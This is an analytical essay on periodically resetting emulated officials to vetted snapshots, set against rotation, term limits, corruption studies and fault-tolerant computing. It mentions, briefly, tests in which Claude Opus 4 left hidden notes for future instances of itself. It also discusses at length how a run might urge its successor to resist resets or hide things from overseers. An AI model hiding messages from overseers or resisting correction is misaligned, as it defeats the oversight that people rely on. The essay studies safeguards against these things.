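Vernor Vinge's novella "The Cookie Monster" (2003) is about people in this position. Dixie Mae Leigh, who has just started work in customer support, receives an insulting email containing details that only she could know. While looking for the sender, she learns that she is a simulation. A professor, Gerry Reich, has copied people's minds without their consent and runs them repeatedly for profit. Some relive the same day. Two hardware researchers, Rob Lusk and Danny Eastland, have begun the same one-year project more than 1,200 times, each time believing it was the first.

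Reich needs the two researchers to build on their earlier discoveries, so he has to give them results from previous runs. Their predecessors have used this to send them a history of their captivity and plans for defeating him, which each year's researchers add to. Resetting returns the researchers' characters to the same starting point, but their plans steadily improve, and the story ends with them expecting to beat Reich one day.

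The email turns out to be from Dixie Mae herself. She knows which insults will make her angry enough to look for an explanation, and her earlier runs have helped refine the wording. A chief inspector would likewise know which arguments her successor finds convincing and which memories move her, and she would have had a year to think about them.

The comparison has limits. Reich's workers never consented, so readers hope that their messages get through, and he cannot easily read their minds. An inspectorate would have a willing official and might have much better tools for observing her. Vinge also invented the outcome. There is a little real evidence from present-day AI. In tests of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4, the model sometimes left hidden notes for future instances of itself, though the notes would probably not have worked in practice, according to a passage from Anthropic's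 report that Kellogg (2025) quotes in *Bluesky Thread*.

### Influence that needs no message

Even if the inspectorate forbade all messages and gave the successor only a list of open cases, her predecessor would still influence her. By December, a laboratory that the predecessor gave a permit in June may have built a new wing, a court may have relied on one of the predecessor's rulings, and parliament may have passed a law she proposed. The staff she trained would still do inspections her way and teach the successor that this is normal.

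Other people also remember what she told them. Months after the reset, a colleague can repeat her opinion of a minister to her successor, without knowing that she hoped this would happen. Her successor can also read any newspaper interview she gave.

Isolating an official from her predecessor makes her less useful. An official who does any work changes something outside her own mind, and a successor who is to continue the work has to find out what has changed. One participant in the online discussion argued formally that the operators can make sure the scientist begins each run equally willing to be reset, but can't guarantee that he stays so, because the world he then encounters may contain information from earlier runs. The operators could isolate a successor completely only by giving her work unconnected with her predecessor's, which might suit a judge who hears one case at a time but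 not someone in charge of an inspectorate.

### Decisions made late in a term

Human officials often try to make their decisions hard to undo before they leave office. After losing the election of 1800, President John Adams appointed John Marshall as Chief Justice and filled a set of newly created judgeships with his supporters. Congress abolished the new judgeships in 1802, but Marshall led the Supreme Court until 1835, long after Adams and his party had lost power.

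Modern administrations also hurry to finish regulations in their last months. In November 2000, Bill Clinton's Labor Department issued a long-planned rule to reduce injuries from repetitive work. Congress and the new president, George W. Bush, cancelled it the following March, using a 1996 law that lets Congress quickly overturn recent rules. In 2017 Congress used the same law against 14 rules from the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Some of the rush is innocent, since a deadline makes people finish work they might otherwise have put off.

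Political appointees also sometimes move into permanent civil service jobs, a practice Americans call "burrowing in". They can then keep influencing a department under a president who would not have chosen them. But an appointee may be the best-qualified candidate for the job, so it is hard to ban the practice outright. Since 2010 the federal government's personnel office has required departments to get its approval before giving such jobs to recent appointees.

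Outgoing presidents act this way largely because they expect the next president to disagree with them. The chief inspector should expect much less disagreement, because her successor will have the values she had a year earlier and will probably reach the same decision after seeing the same evidence. If the chief inspector tries to make a decision hard to reverse when she could simply explain it, that may be because she suspects her earlier self would object. A burst of permanent appointments in her last month would be a useful sign of drift, although she might instead be trying to stop a powerful deputy from undoing her work before her successor understood it.

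The inspectorate could have major decisions from an official's final month lapse unless her successor confirmed them. This would give the successor, who is restored from the vetted snapshot, a say in what the changed official did. But officials who knew about the rule could make their appointments a month earlier, and with yearly resets the office would be unable to make firm commitments for one month in twelve.

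### Governing through a chosen successor

Vladimir Putin kept control more directly after his term ended. Russia's constitution barred him from a third consecutive term as president in 2008, so he backed his ally Dmitry Medvedev, who won the election and made him prime minister. According to The Bulwark, Putin stayed in de facto control during Medvedev's four-year term. Russia also lengthened future presidential terms from four years to six during that time, and Putin returned to the presidency in 2012.

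Few leaders manage to govern through a successor. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) examined every country with constitutional limits on presidential terms since 2000. About a third of the presidents who reached their term limit tried to stay in power. A small number tried to govern through a successor, and two-thirds of them failed. Ecuador's Rafael Correa, for example, supported Lenín Moreno as the next president in 2017, but Moreno soon turned against him and called a referendum that restored term limits and kept Correa from running again.

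A chief inspector would have more reason than Correa to expect her successor to agree with her, because the successor starts as the same person. But she would have less power over her successor than Putin had over Medvedev. Putin stayed in Moscow with allies and a large office, and could make trouble for Medvedev if he disobeyed. An inspector whose run has ended can't reward or punish anyone. She has to rely on persuasion, unless she has retired and stayed in touch or left loyal people around her successor.

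Officials may also try to end resets openly. None of the presidents whom Versteeg and colleagues studied ignored the constitution outright, and about two-thirds of the attempts to outstay term limits involved trying to amend it. In Tajikistan, President Emomali Rahmon won a referendum in 2003 that allowed him two further seven-year terms, and another in 2016 that removed his term limits. A chief inspector's request for two more weeks to finish an investigation could likewise lead to longer extensions and then to an end to resets.

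The record doesn't show that small requests are especially dangerous. Of the 40 attempts by amendment, all 16 to abolish term limits succeeded, while 11 of the 15 to add an extra term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this reflects the presidents more than the proposals, since only very powerful leaders tried to abolish limits. Popular resistance was the usual reason attempts failed, and courts helped presidents stay more often than they stopped them. An inspectorate should therefore worry most about an official who has gathered enough support to get her way in public. A reset erases her memory of those supporters, but they can still encourage her successor.

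### Whether the successor would comply

If an official leaves a message warning her successor that a supplier's certificates are worthless, the successor can check the certificates and has no reason to hide the warning. The case is more difficult if the official asks her successor to resist the next reset or to keep something from her overseers.

An official who receives a message from her predecessor arguing that the resets should stop has a strong reason to report it. She remembers accepting the reset because she thought a year in power might distort her judgement. If that fear was justified, she should have expected such a message from someone at the end of that year.

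But she also has reasons to believe the message. Its writer knows everything she knows and has another year of experience. She trusts her own honesty, probably more than she trusts the operators', and the message will give reasons that seem sensible to her. If she dismissed every opinion she formed in office, she could hardly do the job.

How much a reset official should believe a message from her predecessor depends partly on how often power corrupts her. Suppose it does so in 100 of every 1,000 terms, and in 50 of those she urges her successor to end the resets. In nine of the other 900, she does the same because she has found the operators abusing their position. About 85 percent of these messages (50 of 59) would then come from corrupted predecessors, so the successor should be very suspicious of them.

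Now suppose the examiners chose better, and power corrupts her in only ten terms out of 1,000. She would send five messages from corrupted terms and about ten from sound ones, so only a third would come from a corrupted predecessor. The more reliable the official, the more seriously her successor should take a warning against the system. These figures are invented, and a successor would have only a rough idea of the real ones. A corrupted predecessor would also try to write what an honest one would.

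A successor who thinks a message is probably true could still report it to a judge, who could have its factual claims investigated. A message is most dangerous if she believes it and keeps it secret. She is most likely to do that if it accuses the people to whom she would report it, an accusation that either an honest witness or a clever corrupt official might make. The inspectorate could reduce the danger by letting her report to several bodies that don't control one another, such as a court and a parliamentary committee.

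She could also decide before the scan to report any private message from a predecessor, whatever it contained. Every successor would remember making that decision. It would be easier to keep than one made while reading a moving appeal from herself, though a successor might still tell herself that she had never imagined a case like this one.

An official's successors would tend to respond alike because they all start from the same snapshot. If one finds the argument in a predecessor's secret message irresistible, others probably will too, and the message could last through many terms. But if the first successor reports it, the rest probably would as well. Examiners who discover such a message could show it to test copies with no public powers and see how many agree to keep it secret. This would show whether the argument persuades her, but examiners would still have to check the evidence to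 learn whether it is true.

### A public handover record

The simplest safeguard is to have officials write an official handover record that both their successors and the public can read. The chief inspector would write hers before the reset. A laboratory could then dispute her account of a visit, and staff could point out that she had left out complaints about a favourite policy. If she thought resets should end, she could argue for that openly, and voters and legislators could decide whether to listen.

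Shulman's rule that treaty inspectors may send only short, public messages is a stricter form of the same idea, though he meant it to protect a country's secrets, not to limit what inspectors told their successors. A chief inspector needs to tell her successor much more than whether a site passed. If the inspectorate limited her to 5,000 words, which her successor could read in about 20 minutes, she would have 12 or 13 words for each of 400 open cases. She could say that a laboratory's records are late and its director is helpful, but not explain why she still suspects him.

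A public record would also contain less useful knowledge. Suspects would read it too, so the official could not say which laboratory she planned to search next or who had informed on it. She would also be less frank. An official may tell a colleague in private that a regional manager is lazy, or that she now regrets a decision, but few would publish either remark. The successor would then lose much of what makes a handover valuable, and would still have a long record to read.

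Most offices would do better to publish part of the record at once and seal the sensitive part. A judge and a few members of parliament from different parties could read the sealed part before the successor did, and release each entry once the case it concerned was over. Each extra reader makes a distortion easier to catch but a leak more likely. If each of ten readers had a 1 percent chance of leaking an informant's name, the chance of a leak would be nearly 10 percent. Three or four readers might be enough for names, while a larger group could read the entries on policy.

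Outside readers can't catch everything, because the successor shares the writer's memories and may see a meaning in a sentence that nobody else notices. If test copies of the chief inspector read each record in advance, the examiners could also ask them what they took it to mean. The copies would be the most likely to notice a private appeal but also the most likely to sympathise with it, so the judge should read the record too.

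Officials should be able to put bad news in the record. An official who finds serious wrongdoing and has no official way to report it has a good reason to look for an unofficial one. If a minister makes an improper request, she should be able to report it to the court or the parliamentary committee that day, even if the reset is months away. An investigation would then already be under way when her successor arrived, so the successor would not have to decide whether to trust a secret message about the request.

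## What rotation does that a reset does not

After a reset, the chief inspector can read a good handover record to learn what happened last year, but she is still the same woman. Rotation puts somebody else in the post, and people have valued it for several reasons besides guarding against the slow corruption that resets are meant to prevent.

### Six uses of rotation

In the *Politics*, Aristotle gave two of the oldest reasons for rotation. The first was that citizens who are equals should take turns governing and being governed. He wrote that men had once served their turn as a duty and expected somebody else to look after their interests afterwards, but that in his own day they wanted to stay in office for the profits. The second was that officials can do less harm in a short term than in a long one, and he argued that long terms had turned some officials into tyrants.

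Rotation also breaks up the circle of friends and clients that forms around a post, brings in fresh judgement, and lets a different person review the last official's files. It shows whether powerful people will leave when their terms end, as George Washington did in 1797.

| What rotation does | Does a reset do it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Limits personal corruption | Yes, if the corruption is gradual | The snapshot comes from before the change |
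| Breaks up networks | In part | She forgets her contacts, but they remember her |
| Lets a different person examine the last term | In part | She remembers no favours but has the same blind spots |
| Brings new judgement | No | She returns with the judgement she started with |
| Shares office | No | One person holds the post in every term |
| Tests willingness to leave | No | She hands over to herself |

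Rotation shares office among far more people than resetting does. Athens' two-term limit meant that at least 7,500 citizens sat on its council of 500 over 30 years. An inspectorate that reset its chief every year would have only one chief in that time. She would also never live as an ordinary citizen under rules she had made, an experience Aristotle thought a good ruler should have.

A reset official who audits her own last term doesn't remember taking a favour, so she has no secret to protect. But if she finds that her previous run took one, she learns that she is the kind of person who takes favours, and the board may stop using her snapshot. An honest official would report it anyway, though a successor brought in by rotation would have less to lose by reporting it, and might also notice mistakes that the reset official makes every term.

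Resets also give the public no practice in replacing her. After 30 years of resets, nobody else would have run the inspectorate, so any permanent replacement would be a beginner. If the operators stop her program at the end of each term, nobody finds out whether she would have left willingly.

### The case for keeping a proven official

Aristotle thought it would be better, if possible, for the same people always to rule, just as the same people always make the shoes. He recommended taking turns in office for cities where no citizen was naturally better suited to rule than the rest. A reset is closer to his first choice, because a board that has found an excellent chief inspector can keep her without letting her change.

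Suppose one candidate in ten is unfit in a way that testing misses, and an unfit official does something visibly wrong in half of her terms. A board that appoints a new person every year for 50 years will get about five unfit ones. A board that resets the same official every year, and replaces her only if she visibly misbehaves, should expect about 0.2 unfit terms, because it will probably choose well the first time and a bad choice will last only two terms on average. Each clean term is also evidence that the same official will be safe in the next one, but it isn't evidence about a new appointee.

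The advantage depends on misconduct being discovered. If an unfit official's misconduct were discovered in only one term in 50, the board would still have a one-in-ten chance of choosing her first, and she would then serve an average of about 32 of the 50 years.

Alexander Hamilton made the best-known case against forced rotation in *Federalist* 72, a 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution. He argued that barring a president from serving again would give him less reason to behave well and, if he was greedy, tempt him to take what he could while in office. It would also waste his experience, keep him out of office in an emergency that needed him in particular, and unsettle policy, because new leaders like to change things. Hamilton also doubted that having half a dozen former presidents around like "discontented ghosts" would make the country calmer.

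Resetting the chief inspector avoids some of these problems. The same person is available in an emergency, her policies are likely to stay fairly steady, and no former chief inspectors remain unless the inspectorate lets her predecessors retire. But a reset loses her experience, as rotation does, and it may make Hamilton's first two problems worse, since no run of her can ever serve a second term.

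### Bribery between strangers

In the late 1990s the German government planned to move staff regularly between posts that were vulnerable to corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999, a working paper published as a journal article in 2004) tested the idea on students in Bonn. Half played firms and half played officials, for 30 rounds. In each round a firm could offer an official up to nine units of play money, and she received triple the amount of any bribe she accepted. She then made either an honest decision, worth 36 units to each of them, or a corrupt one, worth 56 to the firm and 30 to her. The corrupt decision cost each of the other 16 people in the session 3 units. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose everything they had earned.

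Abbink paired firms and officials at random in every round and compared the results with an earlier experiment in which each pair had stayed together throughout. The average offer fell from 2.93 units to 1.65, and corrupt decisions fell from 43.3 percent of rounds to 14.3 percent. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to favour the firm in return.

Corruption in this experiment fell by two thirds when the pairs broke up, even though the officials kept their memories and nobody replaced them with better people. The harm therefore came from the relationship within each pair, which a reset does not directly end.

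Abbink had three reasons for expecting rotation to work. An official who moves on cannot expect another bribe from the same firm. The firm has less reason to trust a new official to keep her side of the bargain. Having never dealt with her before, it also cannot easily predict what she will do. A reset helps with the first, because any reward that arrives after the term ends goes to the official's successor. It does little for the other two, because the firm has dealt with her before and knows what she did.

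Even when they would usually face a different official next, Abbink's firms offered an average of 1.20 units more after a corrupt decision than after an honest one. They seem to have treated one official's behaviour as a clue to the next one's. It was a weak clue in their case, but it would be a very good one for a firm dealing with a chief inspector whom the operators have just reset.

The same problem would weaken staff rotation in an office full of copies. If the inspectorate moved twelve copies of the chief inspector between regions every month, a laboratory would lose any private deal it had with one copy, because the next wouldn't know about it. But every copy would have the same character, so the laboratory could make the same offer to each new one.

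Later experiments broadly support Abbink's result, though they differ on whose behaviour changes. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries were less likely to return a favour to a stranger than to a regular partner. German firms expected this and offered bribes less often. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to repaying bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer corrupt decisions. These results don't show that rotation's benefits outweigh its drawbacks in a real office. Abbink did not include the expense of training people for new posts, or the work they do badly while they learn.

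### Mayors who stay

Popular or crafty officials last longer, so studies of real officials have to separate the effects of time in office from the traits that keep someone there. In *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, Coviello and Gagliarducci (2017) studied how Italian mayors' time in office affected the contracts their towns awarded. They compared towns where the mayor had narrowly won another term with towns where the mayor had narrowly lost to a newcomer.

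An extra term reduced the number of firms bidding for each public works contract by about 11 percent. It also reduced the winning firm's discount by 5.7 percent, which added about 3,426 euros to the cost of an average project of 540,000 euros. Local firms won slightly more often, and the largest share of contracts going to any one firm rose by about a quarter. Coviello and Gagliarducci found similar results with a different comparison, based on a 1993 law that happened to allow some mayors one more term than others. Projects also finished about a month later for each extra term, which is evidence against the possibility that experienced mayors were paying more for better work.

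The extra cost is only about 0.6 percent per project, and the researchers had no direct evidence that any mayor had broken the law. They favor the explanation that mayors and contractors need time to find partners they can collude with. In their model, some mayors are willing to collude and others aren't, and no mayor ever changes. A willing mayor meets another contractor at random each term, so the chance that he has met a willing one keeps rising. If each new contractor has a 20 percent chance of being willing, that chance is 36 percent after two terms and 59 percent after four.

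If this explanation is right, the harm again lies in the relationship, and a reset would undo only the official's half of it. The chief inspector would forget that a contractor had been a safe partner, and might suspect a trap when he approached her. The contractor would have to win her trust again, which might take months of a one-year term. But he would already know that she was willing, so he would not have to search for her. The figures cannot rule out that some mayors also became greedier over time, and a reset would help more with them.

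New mayors were also more likely to replace the manager who ran the auctions, while each extra term a mayor served raised the share of auctions run by a single manager by about a fifth. A chief inspector who has been reset has no such reason to change her staff, because she chose them or would have chosen them.

### Every term is the last

Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so only first-term mayors can seek immediate re-election. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used government audits of 476 randomly selected municipalities to compare first-term and second-term mayors. Auditors linked 7.4 percent of the money they examined to corruption under second-term mayors and 5.5 percent under first-term ones. Ferraz and Finan estimated that the chance of re-election reduced the theft of public money by 27 percent.

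The harm seems to have come mainly from the mayors' incentives, which neither a reset nor a new set of contractors would change. Ferraz and Finan could not fully exclude the possibility that second-term mayors had instead learned how to steal or had time to make useful friends, but several results count against it. The gap remained when they compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who had held the office years before. It was widest in places without local media, where a mayor with no election ahead had less to fear. There was also no gap in mismanagement that voters rarely notice, which would probably have worsened too if mayors were simply learning bad habits.

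The finding has become less secure. Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, used a language model to classify 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015. They confirmed the gap for the original period, but found almost none between 2005 and 2012 and a large one again after that. One likely reason the gap nearly vanished in the middle years is that prosecutions became more common and frightened both groups of mayors. Over the whole period, the effect was statistically significant for only one of their three measures of corruption.

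Each run of a reset official is like a mayor in her final term, since she cannot serve again whatever she does. If the operators delete her, no court can punish her afterwards either. A careful board could give her something to lose by letting her retire comfortably if an audit found nothing wrong, or by no longer using her snapshot if the audit went badly, which would matter to her if she cared about her successors. Prospects after office seem to make a difference. Italian mayors who had reached their term limit attracted about 10 percent more bidders than comparable mayors who could run again, and Coviello and Gagliarducci suggest this was because so many had careers to protect. Nearly half of the term-limited mayors later won another post in the same town's government, for example as councillors.

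### Outsiders who remember

Rotation makes a lobbyist start over with a new official every year, but if the same official is reset every year instead, he can keep trying different approaches on her until one works.

Suppose he tries one new approach each term, such as flattery, a job for her nephew or a cleverly biased study. Each approach has a 2 percent chance of working on any given mind. With 50 different officials over 50 terms, he should succeed in about one term (50 × 0.02), and that success won't help him with the next official.

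If the operators reset one official 50 times, an approach that works once will work again in every later term. Suppose an attacker tries a new approach each term until one works, and each has a 2 percent chance of working. The chance that he has found one by term *n* is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. Adding up these chances over 50 terms gives an average of about 18.8 compromised terms. There is a 36 percent chance that he never succeeds, but if he does succeed, he controls the official for about 30 of the 50 terms on average.

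Resets give no protection here. An official who served all 50 terms without a reset would also be compromised in about 19 of them, if she stayed compromised after the first successful attempt. Unlike a reset official, she would remember the failed attempts and might refuse further contact with whoever made them.

Several of these assumptions favour rotation. Real people share many weaknesses, so a bribe that tempted one official would have more than a 2 percent chance with the next. A restored official also reads a different handover record every term, and a trick that worked before may fail if she is busier or more suspicious this year. The lobbyist also has to recognise when he has succeeded, which is harder with a biased study than with a bribe. Other assumptions favour the reset. A real lobbyist might try ten approaches a year, or share results with other lobbyists. If he stole a copy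 of the snapshot, he could practise on it in private, and 200 attempts would give him a 98 percent chance of finding something that worked.

A record of past approaches would narrow the gap. The chief inspector can write down the attempts she refused, but she is unlikely to report the one that worked, so independent reviewers would have to look for it. Suppose they do so after each compromised term, and that a warning in the handover record makes any approach they discover useless. If they discover it one time in ten, the expected number of compromised terms falls from 18.8 to about 7.2. If they discover it half the time, the number falls to 1.9, and if they always do, it falls to one, the same as with 50 different officials. Some approaches, such as a threat to her brother, would work despite a warning. The reviewers should keep the entry secret, since other lobbyists could learn from it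 what works on her.

### Machines restored to a clean state

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), by Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov, addresses a similar problem in computer science. It describes a service that runs on several machines, each holding a copy of the same data. The machines agree on every operation, and the service gives correct answers as long as fewer than a third of them are faulty, even if the faulty ones send false messages. An attacker could still take over the machines one at a time, so each machine restarts regularly from clean code, whether or not anything seems wrong. The attacker would have to capture a third of the machines between restarts, which could be only minutes apart. A restarted machine compares its data with the others' and replaces anything missing or damaged, so it loses much less than a reset official does.

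Restarting a machine removes the intruder but leaves the flaw that let him in. If every machine runs the same flawed program, he can break into all of them the same way, and again after every restart. The guarantee holds only if the machines fail independently. In earlier work, Castro and Liskov recommended that the machines run different programs under different administrators.

If twelve copies of the chief inspector decided together under rules as strict as these, the inspectorate could cope with three corrupt copies. But a lobbyist who found an approach that worked on one copy could use it on all twelve. If the inspectorate instead used three copies each of four different people, an approach that worked on only one of those people would give him three votes, and the other nine copies could still reach a sound decision. To win more votes, he would have to find a second person's weakness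 before anyone noticed that he had exploited the first person's.

### Resetting and rotating together

Shulman's treaty inspectors already combine the two methods, since they work in joint teams of different people and the operators reset them all. A trick that worked on one country's inspectors would probably fail on another's, who could still raise the alarm.

An ordinary office could rotate among a pool of vetted people, with the operators restoring each person's snapshot at the start of each of her turns. The table shows how many of 50 terms the lobbyist could expect to compromise, on the same assumptions as before and with no reviewers.

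| People in the pool | Terms each serves | Compromised terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 18.8 |
| 2 | 25 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.0 |

The first few people in the pool make most of the difference. A pool of five would also provide, to some extent, most of what a reset leaves out. Each official could examine the work of a predecessor with different blind spots. Five people are still a very small share of the public, but the inspectorate would know that it could manage without any one of them. If the board drew the next name at random shortly before each term, a laboratory could not prepare for that particular official.

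The examiners would also have to vet five people for the pool instead of one, and the fifth-best candidate may be noticeably worse than the best. Policy might change every year, as Hamilton feared. His worry about losing a particular leader in an emergency would matter less, because the board could load any member's snapshot early. It could even load someone who had left the pool years before, though she would need to catch up on everything that had happened since. The board could also limit each snapshot to a fixed number of terms and then replace the person for good, which would give outsiders less time to study her.

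An independent reviewer may help more than a larger pool of officials. With no reviewer, going from one official to five reduces the expected number of compromised terms from 18.8 to 5.2. With a single official and a reviewer who uncovers half of the compromised terms, the expected number is 1.9, and adding four more officials lowers it only to 1.8. The reviewer could be a living human with no power to give orders, but the inspectorate would have to replace him regularly. Otherwise the lobbyist could spend all 50 terms trying to influence him.

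## Who decides what counts as corruption, and who controls the reset

A reviewer who finds that the chief inspector took a bribe can easily call it corruption. A change of opinion is harder to judge. Suppose she enforces a rule that bars anyone born in a rival country from working with dangerous viruses, and she supported it when technicians scanned her. During the year she orders 40 dismissals under the rule, meets many of the people dismissed, and finds no sign that any of them passed on secrets. By December she thinks the rule is unjust and wants to stop enforcing it.

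She may have learned something true about the rule, or she may have spent a year listening to laboratory directors who dislike it because it makes hiring expensive. A reset would erase her new opinion in either case.

Such changes are common among officials who serve for a long time. Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, found that virtually every justice of the US Supreme Court since the 1930s had moved to the left or right in office, and some had changed direction several times. In 1972 Justice Harry Blackmun dissented when the court struck down the existing death penalty laws, although he said he personally abhorred the penalty. Two decades of cases convinced him that courts could not apply it fairly, and in 1994 he wrote that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death". He had told a reporter in 1983 that he was no more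 liberal than before. Whether people call his change learning or drift probably depends on whether they share his final view.

### Three signs of drift

*AGI and Lock-in* lists three reasons to suspect that new information has changed a mind's values and not just its beliefs. One is that what the mind wants now plainly contradicts what it clearly stated at the start. If the chief inspector promised before the scan to enforce every rule parliament passed, her refusal to enforce this one contradicts that promise. But she probably also promised to treat people fairly, and she may now think she cannot do both, so her refusal could come from a value the examiners approved. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports something similar in AI programming assistants, which dropped instructions more readily when the instructions conflicted with strongly held values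 such as privacy.

If a fresh copy objects to an accurate summary of the inspector's plans, that is another reason for suspicion. But her reaction may depend on which of several accurate summaries she hears. She might be alarmed to hear that she will stop enforcing a security rule, but persuaded if she hears that she dismissed 40 people and found no spies.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests having limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make the less-informed copy object. A long enough search might find such a summary for almost any change of mind. If each summary had an independent 1 percent chance of provoking an objection, 300 summaries would produce at least one objection 95 percent of the time.

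The copy could question the experienced inspector at length instead, but the more the copy learned, the less she could serve as a check. If a few examiners suspected that the material had corrupted the others, they could alert the operators, who would reset everyone involved. That would protect the office against a persuasive but corrupt official, but it would also let three stubborn examiners erase the conclusions of 97 others who had good reasons to change their minds.

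The remaining sign is a conclusion that depends on the order in which the official hears the arguments. Suppose 100 fresh copies get the same evidence in different orders. Most of those who meet a dismissed technician before reading the security reports oppose the rule, while most of those who read the reports first support it. The test doesn't show which group is mistaken, since the order influenced both. If all 100 copies oppose the rule, they may be right, or they may agree only because the laboratory directors supplied all the evidence.

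An institution that feared drift enough could prevent such disagreements by keeping its officials away from whatever causes them. The inspectorate would then keep dismissing people but stop its inspectors from meeting those it dismisses.

### Judging how the change happened

Another approach is to look at how her opinion changed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of people's conversations with AI models, includes rules for deciding whether a model has distorted someone's values. Under these rules, a changed view counts as genuine moral learning if the person has thought it through and feels that it represents her own values. The inspector's feelings would be weak evidence, but the office's records of her year would show who brought her the evidence, whether she looked for the best case for the other side, and whether anyone who stood to gain controlled what she saw.

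*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The same two duties would make sense for people who reset officials. A reset undoes legitimate changes along with illegitimate ones, so the board would have to preserve the legitimate ones in some other way.

The examiners could avoid much of this by letting someone else decide what is just. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a system in which a central source interprets the institution's goals, and examiners check only that officials understand its rulings and intend to follow them. For the inspectorate, that source could be parliament and the courts. The chief inspector could then call the rule unjust in public and still pass, as long as she enforced it until parliament repealed it, but she would fail if she secretly got rid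 of the next dozen technicians' files, even if she were right about the rule.

This is probably the best answer for an inspector, but it has drawbacks. It makes the interpreter a single point of failure, so *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having several interpreters settle their differences before anyone applies a ruling. It also produces officials who carry out unjust laws until someone tells them to stop. And it can't help a judge on the highest court, whose job is to decide what the rules mean.

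### Fixing an office's values permanently

Suppose each run of the chief inspector takes eleven months to decide that the rule is unjust. If the operators reset her to the same baseline every year, she would oppose the rule for one month in every twelve. Over 50 years, 50 runs would reach the same conclusion, and the operators would erase it each time. If the board shortened her term to ten months, she would never reach it. Someone who wanted to protect the rule could therefore argue for shorter terms and describe them as a precaution against drift.

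The public sometimes needs officials whose values stay fixed. After several violent campaigns, emulated officers who guard polling stations and certify the count might come to believe that the country would be safer if they kept one party out of power. Officers reset to a snapshot from when they respected the constitution would still certify that party's victory. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from becoming permanent, and gives basic human rights as an example of what people might want to protect for a very long time.

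But the same method would preserve the preferences of whoever made the first appointment. Epstein and colleagues found that American presidents can be fairly sure how their appointees will vote at first, but that most justices shift within their first ten years. Presidents therefore can't lock in their ideology on the court for long. If Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had kept her early views, she would probably not have cast the deciding vote in 2003 to uphold a law school's use of race in admissions. A president who could reset a justice every year might keep that justice's early views on the court for centuries.

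Shulman's warning about permanent totalitarianism draws on the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter on the subject in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan argued that the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened mainly because their leaders changed. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Joseph Stalin's slave labourers and killed far fewer people than Stalin had. Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms grew until the Soviet Union collapsed. Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy after Mao Zedong died. In Caplan's view, the new leaders reformed because they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He argued that economic failure did not force them to, because the regimes had been most secure while millions of their people starved.

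He concluded that the most dangerous technologies would be those that solved the problem of succession, such as brain scans that exposed secret doubters in the ruling party, or drugs that kept a dictator alive. A reset could do more than either, because a dictator who lives for centuries may still mellow unless his staff restore him to an earlier state every year. Resets would also keep his secret police from mellowing.

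Resets would also weaken the effect of foreign travel, which Caplan thought important. Senior communists who went abroad saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime could prevent this by closing its borders, but it would then fall behind its rivals in technology. With emulated officials, it could send engineers abroad, collect their technical reports when they came home, and reset the engineers before their doubts spread.

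Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate rose to 25 percent if the number of independent countries fell to one, and dropped to 0.1 percent if the number did not fall. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a figure below 1 percent, from what it calls a highly simplified calculation. These are guesses, but the gap between Caplan's 25 percent and 0.1 percent estimates suggests that a tyranny's use of resets would be most dangerous if it had no other countries to compete with.

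A leader's death may also matter less than Caplan believed. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an analysis in which the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways, including coups. Resetting the dictator would do little to prevent a coup, but resetting his guards might help, since each guard would return to the loyalty he had when the regime chose him.

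Formation Research, a group that studies how societies might become stuck with bad institutions, makes almost the opposite claim, proposing to build regular restarts into powerful digital minds so that none could keep control forever. Each restart would give others a chance to stop the mind from regaining control, and the mind's restored values might no longer suit the world around it.

Whether a reset ends or prolongs control depends largely on what happens to the official's powers. The chief inspector's powers pass straight to her successor, so nobody gets a chance to withhold them. The dictator's staff would hand his powers back just as quickly. If the powers lapsed at certain resets until an outside body granted them again, that body would have a chance to withhold them.

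### Renewing the snapshot

An official restored from an old snapshot can still follow new laws. If parliament repeals the rule about foreign-born staff, the next successor will read the new law and, if she respects parliament, obey it. This works less well as the snapshot ages. A British election official scanned in 1900 would have lived all his life in a country where no woman could vote for Parliament. He might apply the modern law grudgingly, and each yearly reset would restore his reluctance.

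*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution might be designed to resist every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For example, after each general election, the new parliament could be required to choose between re-approving the chief inspector's original snapshot, adopting one from the end of her latest term, and appointing somebody else.

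Letting elected politicians choose the snapshot would give the choice public authority, but they might pick a loyal friend. Parliament could reduce that temptation by having each new snapshot take effect only after the following election, when another party might be in power. Alternatively, an independent commission could review the snapshot every ten years. It would have more time to study the evidence than a newly elected parliament, though someone would still have to appoint its members.

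The reviewers should know what each run believed at the end of her term. If 40 of the last 50 decided the rule was unjust, parliament should hear about it before reapproving the original snapshot. But this is much weaker evidence than 40 different people agreeing, because all 50 runs began as the same person. If the inspectorate rotated among five people and four of them reached that conclusion, the reviewers should probably take it more seriously.

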